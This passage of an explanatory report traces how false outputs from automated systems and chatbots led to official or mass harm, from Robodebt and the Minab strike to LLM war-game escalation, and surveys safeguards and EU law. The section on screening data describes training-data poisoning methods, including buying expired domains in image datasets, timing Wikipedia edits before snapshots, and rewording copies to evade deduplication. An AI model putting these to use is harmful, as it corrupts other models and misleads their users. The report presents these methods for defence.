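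In 2021 an Australian federal judge, Bernard Murphy, said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, more than three years after the expansion, although a royal commission later found that government lawyers had doubted the method's legality as early as 2014. The government refunded the money, but two mothers told the commission that their sons had taken their own lives after being pursued for debts.

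Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with its MiDAS system. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the software could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. When officials later reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings, they upheld about 7 percent. By some estimates, up to about 40,000 people were falsely accused. Some filed for bankruptcy before the state cleared them, and in 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

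Neither system used generative AI. In Michigan the software's output decided the outcome, and in Australia it did so unless the recipient could disprove it. Michigan's error rate was 93 percent, so an official there could have exposed the problem in an afternoon by checking ten random files, about nine of which would probably have contained mistakes. The victims would have struggled to expose it themselves, because each received a private letter about their own debt and had no easy way to know that thousands of others had received the same one.

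### Chatbot output in official files

In the best-known cases with generative AI, officials still made the decision, at least formally. Early in 2025, a programmer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used an OpenAI model to pick out contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained his code and published its analysis that June. The model was used to assess whether the department's own staff could do the work, but it was given only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and almost no information about what the staff did. It also generated false prices, valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars.

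The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as unnecessary. The programmer told ProPublica that he would never recommend acting on the output directly, and the department said its employees had reviewed each contract before cancelling it. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. People made these decisions with support from the AI output, which determined which contracts came under suspicion. It's unclear how carefully anyone checked the model's reasons. The errors most likely occurred because the model was given too little of each document, a problem unrelated to its training data.

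In the autumn of 2025, West Midlands Police in England advised a safety committee in Birmingham on whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa. In its report, the force relied on an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never happened. The committee barred the visiting fans from the Villa match, which took place on 6 November. The chief constable at first told Members of Parliament that the force had not used AI, but in January 2026 he wrote to them that the West Ham match had come from Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot.

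Here too the AI output was only supporting evidence. The police inspectorate found other errors in the force's case, and concluded that officers had looked for evidence to support a ban they already wanted. They probably checked the invented match less carefully because it suited their argument. The correction came two months after the real match, too late for anyone who had wanted to attend.

The US government's May 2025 report on children's health, produced by a commission under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is the mildest of these cases. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies the report cited didn't exist. Some web addresses in its references contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves behind, so somebody had probably used ChatGPT. The White House blamed formatting and quickly replaced the references. The invented studies supported the report's conclusions,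 but Kennedy had held many of those views for years, and there is no sign that a false reference changed a policy.

All three errors got past people whose job was to check. Nobody has traced any of them to a specific flaw in training data, though, and the invented match and studies look like guesses. These guesses led to official action because an employee copied each one into a file, where colleagues had no reason to treat it differently from anything else.

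### What stopped two nuclear alarms

Military officers have much less time to decide. A missile launched from a submarine can arrive within about ten minutes, and one from another continent within about half an hour, so officers have to judge whether a warning is real before anyone can investigate it properly.

Early on 9 November 1979, data from an exercise got into the live warning system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. NORAD's computers displayed a massive Soviet launch, and the same false attack appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber force. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

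Officers took about six minutes to stop the alarm by checking the raw signals from the warning satellites and radars, none of which had detected a launch. The check worked because these sensors were independent of the computer that had produced the false picture. The displays at the other command centres could have been mistaken for confirmation, but they all drew on that one computer. As in Hawaii in 2018, a rehearsal had looked the same as a real attack, and the Americans later moved their testing to a separate site.

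The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, couldn't wait for ground radars, which would detect any missiles only several minutes later. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with five missiles, and because he didn't fully trust the new system. The radars later detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

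Petrov later admitted that he hadn't been sure. He was right partly because the false attack was so odd. If the satellites had reported several hundred launches, as he had been taught to expect, the same reasoning would have suggested a real attack. The American check would still have worked. A language model's errors tend to sound plausible, so they are more likely than a reflection off a cloud to fit what an expert expects. Checking a separate source is therefore a stronger defence against a model's mistake than judging whether the warning is plausible.

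### Language models in simulated crises

No government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear war, but researchers have tested how models behave when put in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran games with eight countries, all controlled by copies of the same model. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each game started with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

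All five models in the experiment tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and even when the scenario started neutral. They often built up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through post-training. Its main justification for one nuclear attack was that it had the weapons. Those models are now of historical interest, and nobody would deploy an assistant without post-training, but the experiment set the pattern for later ones.

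*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested single decisions instead of a long game. It gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, alliances and cooperation. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model recommended markedly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The models also often recommended more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A ministry that bought one of these models might not notice its tendencies unless it compared several models.

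*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) returned to longer games, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (a smaller weapon for military targets) in 95 percent of the 21 games, but all-out attacks on cities were rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it had a deadline. The effect of deadlines is the most relevant result here, since a false alarm also comes with one.

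These figures aren't estimates of what would happen in a real war. Like the simulated bank customers, the models had nothing to lose, and they had presumably learned from many novels and strategy games in which nuclear missiles are launched. Listing nuclear weapons among the available actions also encourages players to use them, and because no humans played under the same rules, it's hard to tell how much of the violence comes from the models. With only 21 games, one or two different outcomes would also change the percentage noticeably.

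In a simulated crisis, researchers can change one detail, such as the deadline or the name of the country, and hold the rest constant to see how a model's advice changes. None of the three studies set out to test a false belief learned in training. A useful experiment would give one player a single false claim, for instance that its rival had moved warheads last week, and measure how much independent evidence that player needed before backing down.

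### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

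The school was next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Gizmodo, citing early findings in *The New York Times*, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which analyses intelligence for the US military, nonetheless labelled the school as a target and passed that label to Central Command, which ran the war.

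An analyst had recorded years earlier that the site looked different, but the note stayed in a separate intelligence tool and never reached the database planners used to draw up the strike list. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures investigators found.

The military's software also warned that some of its Iranian records were out of date, but senior commanders bypassed these warnings, according to CNN's sources. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by Zachary Cohen, reports that their reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts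 had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites for later. That order makes sense for targets that may have moved, such as missile launchers, but a building's use can also change.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might also have caught the mistake, but most of their staff had lost their jobs. These teams help confirm that targets are military and list places that must not be hit, including schools. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by 90 percent. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News adds that the command later refilled a few of the posts. Nobody can be sure that a full team would have found the school.

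A false date misled traders in the United Airlines case because the page gave no sign that the article was old. In Minab, the commanders had a sign that their information was old and overrode it, so better labels on old data would not have been enough by themselves.

In September, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting civilians and acted recklessly. They also reported that the Americans had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but had not adequately verified it. If so, planners may have relied on both an old error about the building and a new one about who was in it.

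The Pentagon has not published its findings. The investigating officer submitted a first version in April, and in October officials were planning to hold the report until after the US elections in November. Most public information about the American decisions therefore comes from unnamed sources, some of whom may want to shift blame.

The delay matters for more than assigning blame, because if other records were equally old, a quick correction could have protected people near later targets. Within a week of the strike, a first assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. But by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources complained that Central Command had also locked away interviews that could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official replied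 that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage.

### What part AI played

In the first weeks after the strike, officials and former officers mostly said AI was not to blame. Those who spoke to *The New York Times* thought it an "unlikely" cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base had probably been on a list that analysts built over decades. Lawfare likewise argued that the fault lay in how the Defense Department selects targets, whether or not AI was involved.

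But by October, a Bloomberg News investigation had reported that the Pentagon's investigators found "over-reliance" on AI to be a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to a summary in The Straits Times. It is unclear from the summary which system people relied on too much, or for what.

Several AI systems could have influenced the strike on the school. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar, satellite and drone data into one picture of the battlefield and proposed ways to strike each target, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Anthropic's model Claude worked inside Maven, where it scanned and summarised documents. The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't establish that the school was among them. One of the databases that held the old intelligence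 was also an AI-powered platform. Amnesty International USA complained that the public still had no information on whether AI had influenced the decision, and noted that Anthropic's chief executive had admitted he didn't know.

On the public evidence, AI may have helped carry a false record into a strike order, but nobody has shown that AI created the falsehood. Human analysts had failed to update the record. If a language model summarised the record, it could have done so accurately and still described a school as a military base. Better training data would not have prevented this, because the error was in the document the model was summarising.

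Armed forces made this kind of mistake before any of these systems existed. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after intelligence staff misidentified the building, partly because their maps were outdated. An intelligence officer doubted the target and tried to raise the alarm before the attack, but no one stopped it.

### Would more AI have saved the school?

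There is a good case that it could have. Albergotti points out that an internet search would have turned up the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel could have flagged the new wall and entrance. The people who reviewed targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike could have asked for such a comparison, but it's unclear whether anyone did. People may get tired or put off checking fixed sites, but software can run the comparison on every target on a list.

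Maven's reported accuracy is a reason for caution. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. These figures date from 2024 or earlier, and the system may have improved since. They also measure only object recognition, so software that does worse than people on this measure could still be useful for detecting changes, such as a new fence at a known building.

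The stronger objection is that reviewers may have too little time to check each target. Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, and commanders can use the saved time to check each target or to strike more targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, which is about 460 a day. If 50 reviewers divided a day's targets among themselves and each worked ten hours, they would have about 65 minutes per target. With 1,000 targets a day, they would have 30 minutes. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Maven project, warned in Albergotti's article of "short-circuiting critical human review".

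More accurate targeting can therefore lead to more mistakes if planners also approve more targets. Suppose, using invented error rates, that planners working by hand approve 100 targets a day and get 2 percent wrong, which leads to two wrong strikes a day. With AI support, they approve 460 a day and get 1 percent wrong, which leads to between four and five. If the armed forces were going to hit the same 5,500 targets either way, however, the lower error rate would reduce the number of wrong strikes from 110 to 55.

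An AI check would also help only if somebody acted on it. The analyst's note and the warnings about old records were correct, and both existed before the missile was launched. A third warning, from an image-comparison program, would have gone to the same hurried commanders. It might have been harder to ignore if it had included a picture of a playground, or if the software had blocked the target until somebody reviewed the warning.

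## What can stop a false statement before the damage is permanent?

Software can block a target until someone reviews a warning, but this delays the strike, and commanders may think the check isn't worth the time. In the 1970s, environmental economists worked out when a delay is worthwhile. Their reasoning helps explain why a safeguard that works well against one kind of false statement can be harmful against another.

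### When waiting pays

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers decisions such as whether to develop wild land whose value is uncertain. Development cannot be undone, but a planner who waits may learn what the land is worth and can still develop it later. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open quasi-option value.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that could become farmland. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. A planner who waits to find out can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on average, compared with 190 for committing now to keep the forest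 for good. Clearing it at once is the best choice only if it brings in more than 230.

The same reasoning applies to a report that may be false. Suppose, using invented figures, that a report is 90 percent likely to be true. Acting on it does 100 units of harm if it's false. Waiting an hour will show whether it's true, but the delay does 5 units of harm if it is. The expected harm from acting now is 0.1 × 100, or 10, while the expected harm from waiting is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. So it's better to wait, even though the report is probably true.

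If the delay cost 20 instead of 5, waiting would have an expected cost of 18 and it would be better to act now. In general, waiting pays if:

p × D < (1 − p) × F × c

- p is the probability that the report is true.
- D is the cost of the delay if it is true.
- F is the cost of acting on it if it is false.
- c is the share of false reports that the wait would expose.

In the example, c is 1. If the hour exposed only half of false reports, waiting would have an expected loss of 9.5 and would barely be worth it. The OECD points out that waiting gains nothing if no further information can arrive.

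When a tsunami is real, delay can kill. Suppose a needless trip uphill does 1 unit of harm and waiting an hour on the beach does 1,000 if the wave is coming. A resident should then leave at once even if the warning is only 10 percent likely to be true, because the expected harm is 0.9 from leaving and 100 from waiting. But the resident should wait for confirmation of an all-clear even if it is 99 percent likely to be true, because returning to the beach on a false one does 1,000 units of harm and staying uphill for another hour does only 1. A chatbot that treats warnings and all-clears alike will be too slow with warnings or too quick with all-clears.

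Waiting can also put a person at a disadvantage when others don't wait. A trader who pauses to check a headline misses the price move because other traders don't pause, and a bank customer who waits may find the money gone. A compulsory delay removes this disadvantage by making everyone wait. This is the best argument for such delays in markets and banks, where asking people to be patient is unlikely to work.

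### Screening the data

Developers can try to filter out a falsehood before a model learns it. Graf and colleagues estimated that the usual filters discard about 94 percent of the planted comments that reach them. But the filters rejected those comments mainly because the surrounding page looked low-quality, so a well-written falsehood on a respectable page would be more likely to get through. Strict filters also remove a lot of text in languages with few web pages, which can create the data voids that attackers exploit.

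Developers also remove duplicates. In 2021, researchers at Google and elsewhere found one 61-word passage more than 60,000 times in a popular collection of web text. Models trained on collections without duplicates reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often. But removing duplicates can make falsehoods either rarer or more common in the data, depending on what people copied. Suppose 900 websites copy the same false story and 100 newspapers each write an accurate one. Removing duplicates cuts the false share from 90 percent to about 1 percent. If instead 900 pharmacies copy a regulator's warning and 100 websites each describe the same myth in their own words, removing duplicates raises the false share from 10 percent to about 99 percent. An attacker can also avoid creating duplicates by having a language model reword every copy, as the cheap medical articles in Alber and colleagues' experiment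 suggest.

Records of origin show where each document came from and when. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists detailed documentation of how developers collect, label and maintain data as one way to learn about its limitations in advance. If a website turns out to be a propaganda outlet, the developer can use such records to find all its documents and exclude them from the next model's training data, though the current model would still have learned from them.

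A digital fingerprint of each training file can reveal tampering. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. In 2023, a team led by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed that an attacker could buy expired web domains on such a list and replace the pictures. For about $60, the team could have controlled 0.01 percent of either of two well-known collections. If the list includes a fingerprint of each original picture, a developer can reject any file that has changed. This check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as a picture that a website has resized.

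The same team pointed out that an attacker could add a falsehood to Wikipedia just before the site makes one of its regular copies. The copy would then contain the falsehood even if volunteers deleted it from the site minutes later. One remedy is to include only edits that have survived for a while. This makes the copy slightly out of date, which matters little for a model that takes months to train.

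Developers cannot tell from any of these records whether a document is true. The *Chicago Tribune* did publish the United article, so an accurate record of its origin would have helped only if somebody had read the date.

### Models that hold back

A model can also decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers, and the arithmetic is the same as for waiting. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above k/(k + 1). For a film's release date, a penalty of 1 point might be enough, so the model should answer if it's more than 50 percent sure. For the maximum dose of a painkiller, a penalty of 20 might be fairer, and the model should answer only if it's more than 95 percent sure.

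Abstention protects people well from a model's guesses but poorly from myths the model learned as facts. It leaves fewer errors, but a larger share of them reach many users in the same form. Abstention therefore reduces the total harm from false answers more than it reduces the risk of mass action.

When a model declines to answer because it is unsure, people get fewer answers, including fewer correct ones. A company whose chatbot often declines may also lose customers to a competitor whose chatbot guesses.

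Current sources can correct some of the errors a model has learned. A chatbot could look up the drug regulator's list of withdrawn tablets instead of recalling one from training, and show the list's date. This works best when an official record exists. In a data void, a search may find only the falsehood, and Grok gave a false all-clear during the tsunami even though it had access to recent posts on X.

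Companies can also stop a chatbot from answering questions on a topic. In July 2024, after President Biden withdrew from the election, X's chatbot Grok gave users the false answer that the deadline to change the ballot had passed in nine states, and it kept doing so for more than a week. Election officials from five states complained, and X then made Grok direct people who asked about voting to an official website. Google had already restricted its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections that year.

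Doing the same in a sudden emergency would be harder. Somebody has to notice the emergency, decide which questions it covers and act before most people have asked. Refusing to answer can also do harm, since a person on a beach who gets a link instead of "leave now" may lose minutes. The chatbot might do better to repeat the official warning word for word, with the time it was issued. It would still have spread Hawaii's false missile alert, but it would also have spread the correction.

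### Trading halts and limits on withdrawals

Markets already have compulsory delays. Under rules that US regulators approved in 2012, an exchange sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 or 10 percent either side for shares above $3. Nobody can trade outside the band. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

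United's shares would have reached the edge of such a band at around $11, and a halt would probably have begun by about 10:58 a.m. That would have prevented sales at $3 during the halt, but trading could have resumed at about 11:03, before Bloomberg posted United's denial at 11:16. The pause would have helped only if the exchange had extended it or if traders had used the five minutes to read the article, which gave United's share price as 97 cents.

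The separate trading halts for the whole US market would not have been triggered by the false tariff headline in 2025, because they start only when the main share index has fallen 7, 13 or 20 percent from the previous day's close, and the headline made prices rise.

Halts have side effects too. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders then struggled to value funds whose shares had stopped trading, and some funds fell far below what their holdings were worth. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it within a week. Its rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On the fourth day, the market closed within half an hour of opening. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt, which pushed prices down further.

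Limits on withdrawals have the same weakness, because a delay that people can see coming may set off the rush it was meant to prevent. US rules from 2014 let some money market funds, which people use much like bank accounts, block withdrawals for up to ten business days if their easily sold assets fell below 30 percent of the total. In the panic of March 2020, investors withdrew money faster from funds approaching that level, and regulators abolished the rule in 2023. A limit that always applies, such as a daily maximum on transfers, gives people less reason to rush, though it inconveniences customers every day.

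Once a run has started, a bank or government can stop all withdrawals, as Cyprus did in March 2013. Its banks stayed closed for nearly two weeks and then limited cash withdrawals to €300 a day. The money stayed in the banks, but people and businesses couldn't use most of it. Persuading customers not to run, as the personal messages in Kazinnik's survey did, costs much less.

Since October 2024, UK banks have also been allowed to delay individual payments by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This rule would rarely apply to customers who move their savings to another bank because of a false rumour, since they usually aren't victims of fraud.

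### Checking before acting

A second source can expose a falsehood if it doesn't make the same errors as the first. An independent sensor check ended the false nuclear alarm of 1979, but a second chatbot is often not independent of the first.

After the 2018 missile alert, Hawaii's emergency agency began requiring two people to approve a test or a real alert, and prepared a cancellation message that staff could send within seconds. In a real attack, the second approval would add a few seconds, a short delay compared with the 38 minutes that people waited for a correction by phone. Requiring a second approval would stop one confused employee from sending a false alert, but not a false warning that both employees had reason to believe.

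Starting with a few people or machines also helps when an action will affect many. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers all at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company has since released such files in stages. An agency that sends debt letters could do the same. If 5 percent of the letters are wrong, a first batch of 100 has a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one mistake, and the agency can investigate before it sends the next 10,000. Staging delays the benefit for everyone after the first batch, which can be dangerous if the file protects computers against a new attack.

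Staging is less effective against a chatbot's false answer about a tablet, because each patient decides separately and nobody controls the order in which they act. It could work for the pharmacy chain's software if the software had to get approval before cancelling more than, say, 5 percent of a medicine's orders in one day.

An appeal before enforcement lets the person affected point out an error before it causes harm. In 1970, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a state must hold a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Court weighed the burden on the government against how much the person would lose, how likely a mistake was and how much more accurate a hearing would make the decision. These factors resemble the terms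 in the formula for waiting. The case for waiting was very strong in Michigan, where about 93 percent of the reviewed fraud findings were wrong.

Appeals are slow and depend on people knowing how to use them. They protect people much better if the government has to prove its claim first, which it didn't have to do under Robodebt.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on these questions. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems to examine where their training data came from and look for gaps. The data must also be relevant, representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. Other articles in the same chapter require protection against data poisoning and require human supervisors to know about automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or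 other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed even if the standards are late again. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

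These duties wouldn't cover most everyday chatbot answers even after 2028, because asking a general chatbot about medicine doesn't make it a high-risk system. They might not cover Robodebt either. The high-risk list includes systems that decide on public benefits, but software that only divides a yearly total by 26 may not count as AI.

Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. Legal 500 lists these as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The documentation must describe where the data came from and how the developer cleaned it, but the rules don't require the data to be accurate.

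The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it record how they select data and detect unsuitable sources. Developers of the most capable models also promise to assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation comes closest to the warning, but it covers strategic attempts to distort what people believe or do. A company would have to assess accidental falsehoods only if it identified them as a further large-scale risk. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten to report a death, after learning that their model was involved. These reports could help prevent a second disaster, but most would arrive after a bank run had ended.

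The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. Countries have made only political commitments, not treaties, about AI in nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Russia joined neither statement. These commitments cover who makes the decision but not the accuracy of what that person is told, so a president could order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack and still comply with them.

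### Where the rules stop

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked whether large companies publicly acknowledge the risks in the MIT database. They searched annual reports and other documents from 200 companies, including the 100 largest in the world. The table compares the coverage of EU rules on AI with the share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge the risk nearest to each link.

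| Link | What the EU's AI rules cover | Companies that acknowledge the nearest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed data | Quality duties for high-risk systems, documentation for general models | 15% (security vulnerabilities) |
| False statement | Accuracy duties for high-risk systems | 16% (false information) |
| Belief | Human oversight of high-risk systems, notice that a chatbot is AI | 6% (overreliance) |
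| Mass action | No specific rule | 1% (multi-agent risks) |
| Irreversibility | No specific rule | – |

A company may manage a risk that it doesn't mention. Of the 100 companies, 71 reported some kind of safeguard, though rarely in enough detail to show which risk it addressed. The sample also excludes several leading AI developers because they aren't listed on a stock exchange. But Saeri and colleagues point out that the AI Act doesn't require companies to report publicly on the AI risks they face. A bank's customers and regulators may therefore have no easy way to learn that it relies on the same model as its rivals.

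Disclosure can change behaviour when the law requires it. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British companies required to publish their carbon emissions cut them by about 8 percent relative to similar European companies. Disclosure also has some expert support. In early 2025, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 US specialists to rate 11 kinds of measure for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). The group was pessimistic about most, and thought mandatory audits and safety standards were among the least promising. It favoured voluntary standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks. The panel was small and from one country, and its views are now more than a year and a half old.

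Rules that address mass action, such as trading halts, cover particular industries and apply whatever caused the rush. No similar rule covers a hundred thousand patients who stop taking a tablet in the same week. A drug regulator can deny the false claim, but it first has to learn what a chatbot told the patients, and only the chatbot's developer can easily find that out.

The developer could also help correct the falsehood. It can often block a false answer for new users within hours by changing the chatbot's instructions, without retraining the model. It could then search its records for people who had already received the answer and write to them. Searching private conversations raises privacy concerns, and some services don't keep records of them. But a message would reach the patients who had asked about the tablet sooner than a press release, which they might never see. The AI Act doesn't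 require the developer of a general chatbot to send such a message.
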